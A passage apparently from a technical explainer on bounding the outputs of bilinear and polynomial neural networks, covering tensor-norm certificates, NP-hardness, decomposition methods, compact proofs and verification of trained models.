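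We can take these directions into account at little cost. Flatten the first layer's symmetrised tensor into a matrix F with one row for each output and one column for each pair of inputs, and let M be the symmetric matrix of the second layer's output. For a unit vector x, the n² products x_i x_j form a unit vector x̂, and

f(x) = x̂ᵀ FᵀMF x̂.

So |f(x)| is at most the largest absolute eigenvalue of FᵀMF. This matrix has n² rows, but it has the same nonzero eigenvalues as MG, where G = FFᵀ contains the inner products between the first layer's output slices. At width 768, MG is 768 × 768, and we can compute G directly from the weights.

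For the cancelling network, MG has only the eigenvalue 0, so the bound is exact. It is not exact when the cancellation appears only after expanding the polynomial. If the first layer outputs x₁², x₂² and x₁x₂ and the second computes z₁z₂ − z₃², the network is again identically zero, because x₁² · x₂² = (x₁x₂)². But the three slices are perpendicular, and the bound doesn't reflect that the two terms are the same polynomial.

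| First layer | Second layer | True maximum of \|f\| | Product of exact layer norms | Eigenvalue bound from MG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂, x₁x₂ | z₁² − z₂² | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| x₁², x₂², x₁x₂ | z₁z₂ − z₃² | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| u_i u_j for the triangle with an extra edge | 2 Σ z² | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

The product bound in the last row is exact, but only because it uses the exact norm of the edge map, which is the hard part to compute. Testing whether a network is identically zero is much easier than bounding it. A nonzero polynomial is nonzero at almost every point, so evaluating the network at one random input gives the correct answer with probability 1.

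### Residual connections and constants

Most deep networks add each layer's input to its output, which is called a residual connection. The layer then computes x + B(x, x), which mixes degrees 1 and 2. To make it homogeneous again, we append a coordinate t to the input and set t = 1. The layer becomes

(x, t) → (t·x + B(x, x), t²),

where every term has degree 2 and the last output passes the constant on to the next layer. Biases work the same way. Dooms and colleagues add the constant for a practical reason as well. Without it, a network of L layers has only terms of degree 2^L, while many real problems depend on terms of low degree.

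The added coordinate changes the domain from the unit ball to the flat disc of points (x, 1) with ‖x‖ ≤ 1, whose lengths are between 1 and √2. If the homogeneous form is at most N on the unit sphere in n + 1 dimensions, the output of an L-layer network is at most N · 2^(2^(L−1)), which is 4N for two layers and 16N for three.

This bound isn't tight in general, because the sphere in n + 1 dimensions also contains directions with t < ‖x‖, and these correspond to inputs x/t outside the ball. For example, stack the layer x + x² twice with a single input. At x = 1 the first layer gives 2 and the second 6, the maximum for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1. The homogeneous form is

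xt³ + 2x²t² + 2x³t + x⁴,

which has a maximum of about 1.70 on the unit circle, so the bound is 6.8. The form reaches this maximum at x/t ≈ 1.7, which is not an allowed input. A sum-of-squares program can exclude such inputs by including the constraint ‖x‖² ≤ t², and in this example it proves the exact value 6. Its size grows quickly with depth, however. For 25 variables, the smallest Gram matrix has 325 rows for two layers without constants and 20,475 for three.

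Residual connections don't make the problem easy. If the network embeds u in a larger space, the first layer can write the edge products to unused coordinates, and the second can write twice the sum of their squares to another unused coordinate. The maximum of that last coordinate is still 1 − 1/ω(G).

### Attention without softmax

A transformer also has attention layers, which move information between the tokens of a text. For each pair of positions, an attention head computes a score by multiplying a linear function of one token's vector (the query) by a linear function of the other's (the key). A standard head then uses softmax to turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values, which are also linear functions of the tokens' vectors. Softmax isn't a polynomial, but it limits the output's length, because an average is never longer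 than the longest value.

Without softmax, each attention score is quadratic in the input, and multiplying it by a value gives a cubic output. The networks of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues multiply two scores for each pair of positions, which gives a quartic, and multiplying by the value raises the degree to 5. One such attention layer followed by a bilinear layer has degree 10, and a stack of L such blocks has degree 10^L.

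One softmax-free attention layer is enough for hardness, even with a single output and a single token. The token's vector encodes a graph G, with one variable u_i for each vertex and one variable w_ij for each edge. The layer has one head for each vertex i, with value u_i and score Σ u_j w_ij over the edges from i to higher-numbered vertices. The heads sum to Σ u_i u_j w_ij over the edges of G, which is the cubic clique form, and its maximum on the unit ball determines ω(G). In the degree-5 version, biases can set the second score to 1, which leaves the same cubic form.

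For these layers, *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* shows how to compute the product of two scores in time that grows linearly with the length of the text, whereas softmax attention takes quadratic time. But the time also grows with the cube of the head's dimension, and the rank of the score matrix is limited. The paper's trained models normalised their queries and keys, so they weren't polynomial throughout.

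### What researchers have decomposed

The most direct way to analyse a stack is to apply the eigenvector method layer by layer, starting from the output. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce and colleagues did this for a two-layer network trained on MNIST digits. Each second-layer eigenvector serves as an output direction for the first layer, where it has its own eigenvectors. Each digit typically had one prominent positive and one prominent negative eigenvalue in the second layer. For the digit 6, some of the first-layer eigenvectors derived from the positive one showed sharp strokes of a 6, while some derived from the negative one looked like a vague 6. Pearce and colleagues suggest that this helps the network reject other digits that resemble a 6.

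The number of first-layer eigenvectors grows exponentially with depth. At the model's width of 300, two layers give up to 90,000 for each digit, and three would give 27 million. Pearce and colleagues consider the method unlikely to be useful for very large models or models with attention.

Dooms and colleagues avoid this growth by compressing the directions between layers. Their method has three steps:

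1. Starting at the input, rewrite each layer so that its output slices are orthonormal, and move the remaining matrix into the next layer.
2. Starting at the output, compute a Gram matrix for each connection between layers. Its eigenvalues measure how much each direction contributes to the tensor of the whole network.
3. Remove the directions with the smallest eigenvalues.

They applied it to a three-layer network of width 256 with about 85% accuracy on SVHN. Removing about 70% of the directions left the accuracy unchanged. The effective number of directions at the four connections was 2.1, 3.3, 13.3 and 5.7, compared with 83 to 229 from a separate singular value decomposition of each layer. As in the cancelling example, a layer can produce large outputs in directions that the rest of the network ignores.

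Products with the constant coordinate made up about 90% of the norm of the first two layers, so these layers were close to linear. This let Dooms and colleagues trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the input, where they looked like digits. The method takes time proportional to the fourth power of the width, and they haven't shown that deeper networks have such simple structure.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues extend their similarity measure to deep networks in a similar way. To compare two networks, they compute the inner products between the first layers' output slices, use these to compute the inner products for the second layers, and continue layer by layer. Each bilinear layer requires only a few matrix products. They applied the measure to 101 saved versions of a two-layer, attention-only language model with 2.9 million parameters. It showed sharp transitions between stages of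 training, while the other measures separated only the earliest versions from the rest.

For stacked layers, however, the similarity can be low even when two networks compute the same function. The measure symmetrises each layer separately, because symmetrising the whole tensor would require writing it out. Suppose one network squares x₁ and x₂ and then multiplies the results, while another multiplies x₁ by x₂ and then squares the product. Both compute x₁²x₂², but their similarity is 0, because the slices of x₁² and x₂² are perpendicular to the slice of x₁x₂. A similarity of 1 still proves that the functions agree up to a positive factor.

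### Bounds that hold for every input

None of these decompositions comes with a stated bound on the network's outputs over all inputs, but two of them imply one. Dooms and colleagues show that the tensors of the original and compressed networks differ in Frobenius norm by at most ε times the norm of the original, and leave a bound on the loss for future work. Their condition sums fourth powers of the singular values, while the standard proof needs squares. Since the Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, the outputs of a three-layer network on the unit ball change by at most 16ε times the norm of the whole tensor, where the factor 16 comes from the constant coordinate. The recursion of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues similarly gives the Frobenius norm of the difference between two bilinear networks, which bounds their largest disagreement. Like the Frobenius bound for a single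 tensor, both bounds may be very loose.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a general standard for such explanations. An explanation is faithful if it lets us reconstruct each component to within a tolerance ε, using an error measure that the user chooses and that may cover only selected data. They argue that accurate descriptions of the components then give an accurate description of the whole. When ε is above 0, the accuracy of the whole depends on the layer norms. If the reconstructed first layer is off by at most ε on the unit ball, the second layer can increase the error to N₂(2N₁ε + ε²).

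Work on robustness does give bounds for every input. Zhu, Latorre and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling the Complexity and Lipschitz Constant improves polynomial nets*, study networks that multiply k linear functions of the input entry by entry and then apply a matrix C. If every input coordinate lies between −1 and 1, changing each coordinate by at most δ changes each output by at most

δ · k · ‖C‖_∞ · ‖U₁‖_∞ ⋯ ‖U_k‖_∞,

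where U₁, …, U_k are the matrices of the linear functions and ‖·‖_∞ is the largest sum of absolute values in a row. This takes almost no time to compute, but it has the same weakness as the product of layer norms. For a network that computes x₁x₂ − x₁x₂, it allows changes of up to 4δ. They also prove a similar bound for networks in which each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by a linear function of the original input. There, the degree grows by only 1 per layer.

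Zhu and colleagues mainly use the bound to guide training, by keeping the matrix norms small. On Fashion-MNIST, an attack that changed each pixel by up to 0.1 reduced a degree-10 network's accuracy from 88.5% to 1.9%. With the norms constrained, accuracy under attack was 47.9%, and accuracy on clean images didn't fall. The 47.9% was measured against one attack, so a stronger one could lower it. They note that their bounds may not be the tightest, and the survey *Hadamard product in deep learning* (2025) still lists tighter bounds as an open question.

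Exhaustive search can give exact answers for a limited region, such as all small changes to one image. *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (2022) uses branch and bound, which splits the region into pieces and bounds the output on each with a convex function. The method discards pieces that can't contain the minimum and splits the others further until the upper and lower bounds nearly agree. Unless P = NP, such a method must take more than polynomial time on some networks.

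## Does the hardness matter for trained networks?

For a trained network, NP-hardness is an obstacle only to guarantees that cover every input in some set. Researchers can still describe what a layer typically does or report the largest output a search has found. Whether such a guarantee is infeasible in practice depends on the weights, the set of inputs and how much researchers already know about what the network computes. There is little evidence on this, and most of it comes from networks that aren't bilinear.

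### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose a researcher studies the weights of a bilinear layer and concludes that its output stays below 1. This could mean any of three things:

- **Typical inputs give less than 1.** The evidence is a measurement on data. One example is the high accuracy that Pearce and colleagues measured after discarding most eigenvectors of a digit classifier.
- **No input that a search tried gives more than 1.** The largest value found is a lower certificate, which can't establish the bound.
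- **No input in the ball gives more than 1.** This needs an upper certificate, and only here does the hardness apply.

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) makes a similar distinction between heuristic attacks, incomplete verifiers and complete verifiers. An incomplete verifier uses a set that contains all the outputs the network can produce, and possibly others, so it may fail to confirm a true claim. A complete verifier always reaches an answer if it has enough time. For tensor norms, power iteration corresponds to an attack, flattening to an incomplete verifier, and branch and bound to a complete one.

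### One network is not a family

An NP-hardness theorem concerns algorithms that must be right for every tensor of every size. It does not rule out computing the norm of a single network quickly, since that norm is one fixed number. The hard tensors in the proofs are built from graphs, and there is no known reason why training should produce them.

Deciding whether an ordinary ReLU network keeps its label under all small changes to an input is NP-complete, yet the survey *SoK* (2020) reports that branch-and-bound methods verify networks with up to 100,000 neurons within several minutes. This holds only for networks that developers train specifically to be easy to certify, so it doesn't show that networks are usually easy to verify.

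Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, propose a measure of difficulty for individual networks. Their algorithm calculates how far an input is from the boundary between two classes by finding all the stationary points of the distance and keeping the nearest real one. The measure, called the Euclidean distance degree, is the number of complex stationary points. A general cubic boundary in n variables has 3(2ⁿ − 1) of them, about 100 million for n = 25.

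Special weights can give far fewer stationary points. For example, the distance from a general point in the plane to an ellipse has four stationary points, while the distance to a circle has two. Alexandr and colleagues found such a drop for attention layers without softmax, where the distance to the boundary has fewer stationary points than it does for a general cubic boundary in the same number of variables. But the weights that lower the count are rare, as circles are among ellipses. Training is unlikely to reach them by chance, so the reduction has to come from the architecture.

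### Low rank plus a remainder

A more specific reason for optimism is that training often produces matrices with only a few large eigenvalues or singular values. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers that output the largest number in a list. They found that the matrix of attention scores between tokens had a largest singular value of about 7,800 and a second largest of about 13. In the image classifiers of Pearce and colleagues, weight decay, which penalises large weights, reduced the number of important eigenvectors, while noise in the training images increased it.

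To get a guarantee from a low-rank approximation, we have to bound the part it leaves out. For one output direction, that bound is the largest discarded eigenvalue.

Pearce and colleagues studied a negation feature whose matrix had outlying eigenvalues of 0.62 and −0.66, while typical interactions between different features had a standard deviation of 0.004. If the rest of the 512×512 matrix behaved like a random symmetric matrix with entries of that size, its eigenvalues would reach about 2 · 0.004 · √512 ≈ 0.18. The description with two eigenvectors would then be off by up to 0.18 on the unit ball, about a quarter of the magnitude of the larger eigenvalue. This guarantee is usable and takes one matrix computation to obtain.

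Suppose that all 512 output directions left remainders of this kind, with independent entries. By the comparison inequality for Gaussian variables, the true norm of the whole layer's remainder would be between about 0.18 and 0.31 on average. Flattening would give an upper bound of about 2.2, more than three times the leading eigenvalue. The truncated layer would be accurate on every input, but this bound would be nearly useless as a guarantee. These numbers are extrapolated from one feature, and nobody seems to have measured the remainder of a whole trained layer.

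### Which inputs count?

The unit ball contains many inputs that a network will never receive. On the scale that Pearce and colleagues use, an average digit has norm 0.3, and a digit with added noise of norm 1 is heavily distorted but still recognisable. Because a quadratic output grows with the square of the input's length, the bound for a ball of radius 1 is about 11 times the bound for a ball of radius 0.3.

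Normalisation layers confine the inputs further. Some rescale every activation vector to a fixed length, which puts it on a sphere, the domain of the spectral norm. Layer normalisation also subtracts the mean, so the coordinates sum to 0 and the vectors lie on a sphere with one dimension fewer. Restricting a tensor to this smaller sphere may lower its norm, but the restricted tensor can be any tensor in n − 1 variables, so computing the norm is still NP-hard. The learned rescaling that usually follows can be absorbed into the weights.

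Using these constraints still makes certificates tighter. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracks a bounded set of inputs through the blocks of a transformer, exactly preserving the zero mean and the constraint that attention weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. This certifies properties of attention near one input, for example that the same k tokens remain the most attended.

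The data might narrow the set further. If activations stayed within a few directions, we could compress the tensor to those directions and compute its norm by a grid search. But attacks often use directions that are rare or absent in the data. For example, the adversarial masks that Pearce and colleagues built from edge pixels changed only pixels active in fewer than 1% of images. A guarantee that applied only to images with those pixels blank would not have covered this attack.

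A small neighbourhood of one input is a much easier domain. Take a two-layer network whose margin between two classes is a quartic form f, and let N be the largest value of |f| on the unit ball. For an input x₀ of length at most 1 and a change z of length at most ε, expand f(x₀ + z) in powers of z:

- The terms up to degree 2 form a quadratic polynomial. Its minimum over the small ball is a trust-region problem, which has an efficient exact solution.
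- The remaining terms are 4T(x₀, z, z, z) + T(z, z, z, z), where T is the symmetric tensor of f. They are at most 4Nε³ + Nε⁴.

For ε = 0.1 the remaining terms are at most 0.0041N. Even if our upper bound on N is ten times too large, the uncertainty in the margin is only about 4% of N. A guarantee for the whole unit ball would need at least 10ⁿ such neighbourhoods, because each has 10⁻ⁿ of the ball's volume.

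Local guarantees can also support explanations. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) search for circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour. They use neural network verifiers to prove that a circuit agrees with the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs, whereas standard circuit analysis checks agreement only on a sample of inputs.

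### Weights that look random

The argument from low rank is weakest if a layer represents many more features than it has dimensions. Researchers who train sparse autoencoders assume something like this, and Pearce and colleagues used dictionaries with 4 to 16 times as many features as the layer had dimensions. With so many features, their directions must overlap, and the overlaps can look like noise.

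As an extreme case, take a bilinear layer with 512 inputs, 2,048 hidden units and 512 outputs, the size of the layers in Pearce and colleagues' smallest language model. Let all the weight vectors be random unit vectors. No unit is stronger than the others, so there are no weak ones to truncate. An input halfway between the two input vectors of one unit produces an output of length about 0.5. The flattening upper bound is about 2.1, and sum-of-squares programs are far too large at this width to narrow the gap. A trained layer is certainly less random, but how much less is an empirical question.

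A single strong direction could be hard to detect in such weights. For example, the weights could be independent noise with standard deviation 0.004 at width 512, plus one term λ y⊗v⊗v, where y is an output direction and v an input direction. If we know y, we only need the matrix B_y, where the term produces an outlying eigenvalue once λ exceeds 0.004 · √512 ≈ 0.09. If we don't know y, the known efficient methods need λ to be of order 0.004 · 512^(3/4) ≈ 0.43. The second figure omits constants, so it is only a rough guide to the size of the gap.

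A hidden term between these strengths could determine the layer's largest output without those methods finding it. The example also shows that a little knowledge can help a lot. In a classifier, the output directions are the classes, and there are few to check. That may be why a backdoor in an SVHN classifier showed up more clearly in the output for the digit 9 than in all the outputs together.

### Proofs that start from an explanation

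If researchers understand how a network works, they may be able to prove a bound without searching over inputs. This is consistent with the result that some true bounds have no short proofs, because a particular network may have structure that allows one.

Gross and colleagues tested this on 151 one-layer transformers with attention but no other layers. Each transformer receives four numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. The explanation is that the network pays much more attention to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. The researchers turned this into 102 proof strategies, each of which computes a lower bound on accuracy over all 64⁴ ≈ 16.8 million inputs. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it:

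| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check the network's three paths separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also group similar inputs and assume the worst in each group | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also use low-rank approximations for two of the paths | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| Shortest asymptotic running time | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

Splitting the network into paths makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Each further reduction in length lowers the guarantee substantially. Gross and colleagues found that, at a fixed proof length, the guarantee was tighter for networks whose attention matrix was closer to rank 1.

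A proof's guarantee can become nearly useless if the proof bounds the remainder poorly. With a low-rank approximation of the path that bypasses attention, the guaranteed accuracy was 63.3% when the proof bounded how much the remainder's entries can differ within each row, since these differences determine the network's answer. The guaranteed accuracy fell to 0.0003% when the proof bounded the remainder using only its singular values.

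Worst-case error bounds also get looser as they are combined. The attention matrix is a product of several matrices, and a rank-1 approximation of the product has a small error. If we instead approximate each factor and assume that the errors combine in the worst possible way, the bound is orders of magnitude too large and the guarantee becomes trivial. Bounding a stack of bilinear layers by the product of the layers' norms has the same weakness. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't combine in the worst way.

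Two later studies applied the method to networks with ReLU layers. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, trained 100 networks to combine two permutations of five objects. According to their explanation, the network's answers respect a symmetry, so a single run of an idealised copy covers all 14,400 pairs of permutations. The proof bounds how far the real network is from the copy. Checking the proof took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair.

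The guaranteed accuracy averaged 50.4% across all the networks. It averaged 91.7% for the 55 networks that fitted the explanation, and was 0% for many of the others. An earlier explanation of the same kind of network gave a bound of 0% for every network. Wu and colleagues regard a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation, but a poor bound as weak evidence against it, because the proof may use unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions.

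Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, give the clearest measurement of the gap between a certificate and the truth. Their network adds two numbers modulo 59 with 512 ReLU neurons. They explain the layer as a numerical integral, in which each neuron contributes the area of one rectangle under a curve. From this they bound the relative error of the approximation in time proportional to the number of neurons:

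| Frequency in the network | Actual error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The certified errors are more than ten times the actual errors. They still count as a success, because a proof that used no understanding of the network would not give a bound below 1. Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to errors in neighbouring rectangles that partly cancel, and they don't know how to account for this cancellation without a lot of computation.

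Since then, researchers have used compact proofs mainly to judge explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats them as a way to score an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. The practical obstacle is that someone must write each proof by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to generate one from a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary of features shared between several layers. If the dictionary's error at one layer is at most ε, the error at the next is at most Kε plus a new error, where K is an upper bound on how much the layer can magnify differences.

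This gave a useful bound for a single layer of a 33-million-parameter language model but not for the whole network. Much of the new error arises when several features act on the same neuron. On average, the strongest feature accounted for 30% of a neuron's total input. Adding a penalty during the dictionary's training raised this share to 80% but also increased the dictionary's reconstruction error by about 20%. In a bilinear layer, the interactions between features are explicit entries of a matrix, which should make this error easier to bound, but nobody appears to have tried.

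### Comparing attacks with certificates

The most direct test of whether hardness matters would be to compute, for the same trained network, the largest output that search finds and the smallest upper bound that anyone can prove. If the two nearly agree, the norm is approximately known, even if the general problem is hard.

For small changes to one image, *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* computes both sides on polynomial networks trained on three image datasets. Gradient descent on the margin between two classes gives an attack. Gradient descent on a convex function that lies below the margin gives the certificate. To build this function, the method adds

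α Σ (z_i − l_i)(z_i − u_i)

to the margin, where l_i and u_i are the limits for pixel i. The sum is never positive inside the box, and a large enough α makes the result convex. The two functions differ by at most α Σ (u_i − l_i)²/4, so halving every side of the box cuts the gap to a quarter. But halving every side also splits a box with d pixels into 2^d boxes, and this is where the exponential cost can appear.

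For the largest output of a trained bilinear layer over a whole ball, no published experiment seems to report both numbers. The tools exist at small sizes, and an experiment could run as follows:

1. Reduce images of digits to between 5 and 25 coordinates and train bilinear classifiers on them. Sum-of-squares programs can handle quartic forms of this size.
2. For each network, run the alternating method from many random starts to get a lower certificate. Compute upper certificates from flattening and from sums of squares.
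3. Repeat this for the same tensors with their entries shuffled, which keeps the sizes of the entries but destroys any structure that training produced.
4. Compare how the ratio of the upper to the lower certificate grows with the number of coordinates.

If the ratio stayed near 1 for trained layers and grew for shuffled ones, the hardness would matter little at these sizes. If it grew similarly in both, training wouldn't help. The theoretical factor n^(1/4) only rises from 1.5 to 2.2 between 5 and 25 coordinates, so the experiment would need many networks of each size to detect that growth. Varying the number of features a network must represent would test the concern about packing. Adding a hidden trigger of known strength would show whether the search misses peaks.

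Modular addition would be a good further case. Yip and colleagues note that Andrey Gromov studied a version with quadratic activations, which is a bilinear layer, and gave a formula for what the network computes, but didn't establish that trained networks follow it. A compact proof based on the formula could be compared directly with flattening and sums of squares on the same weights.
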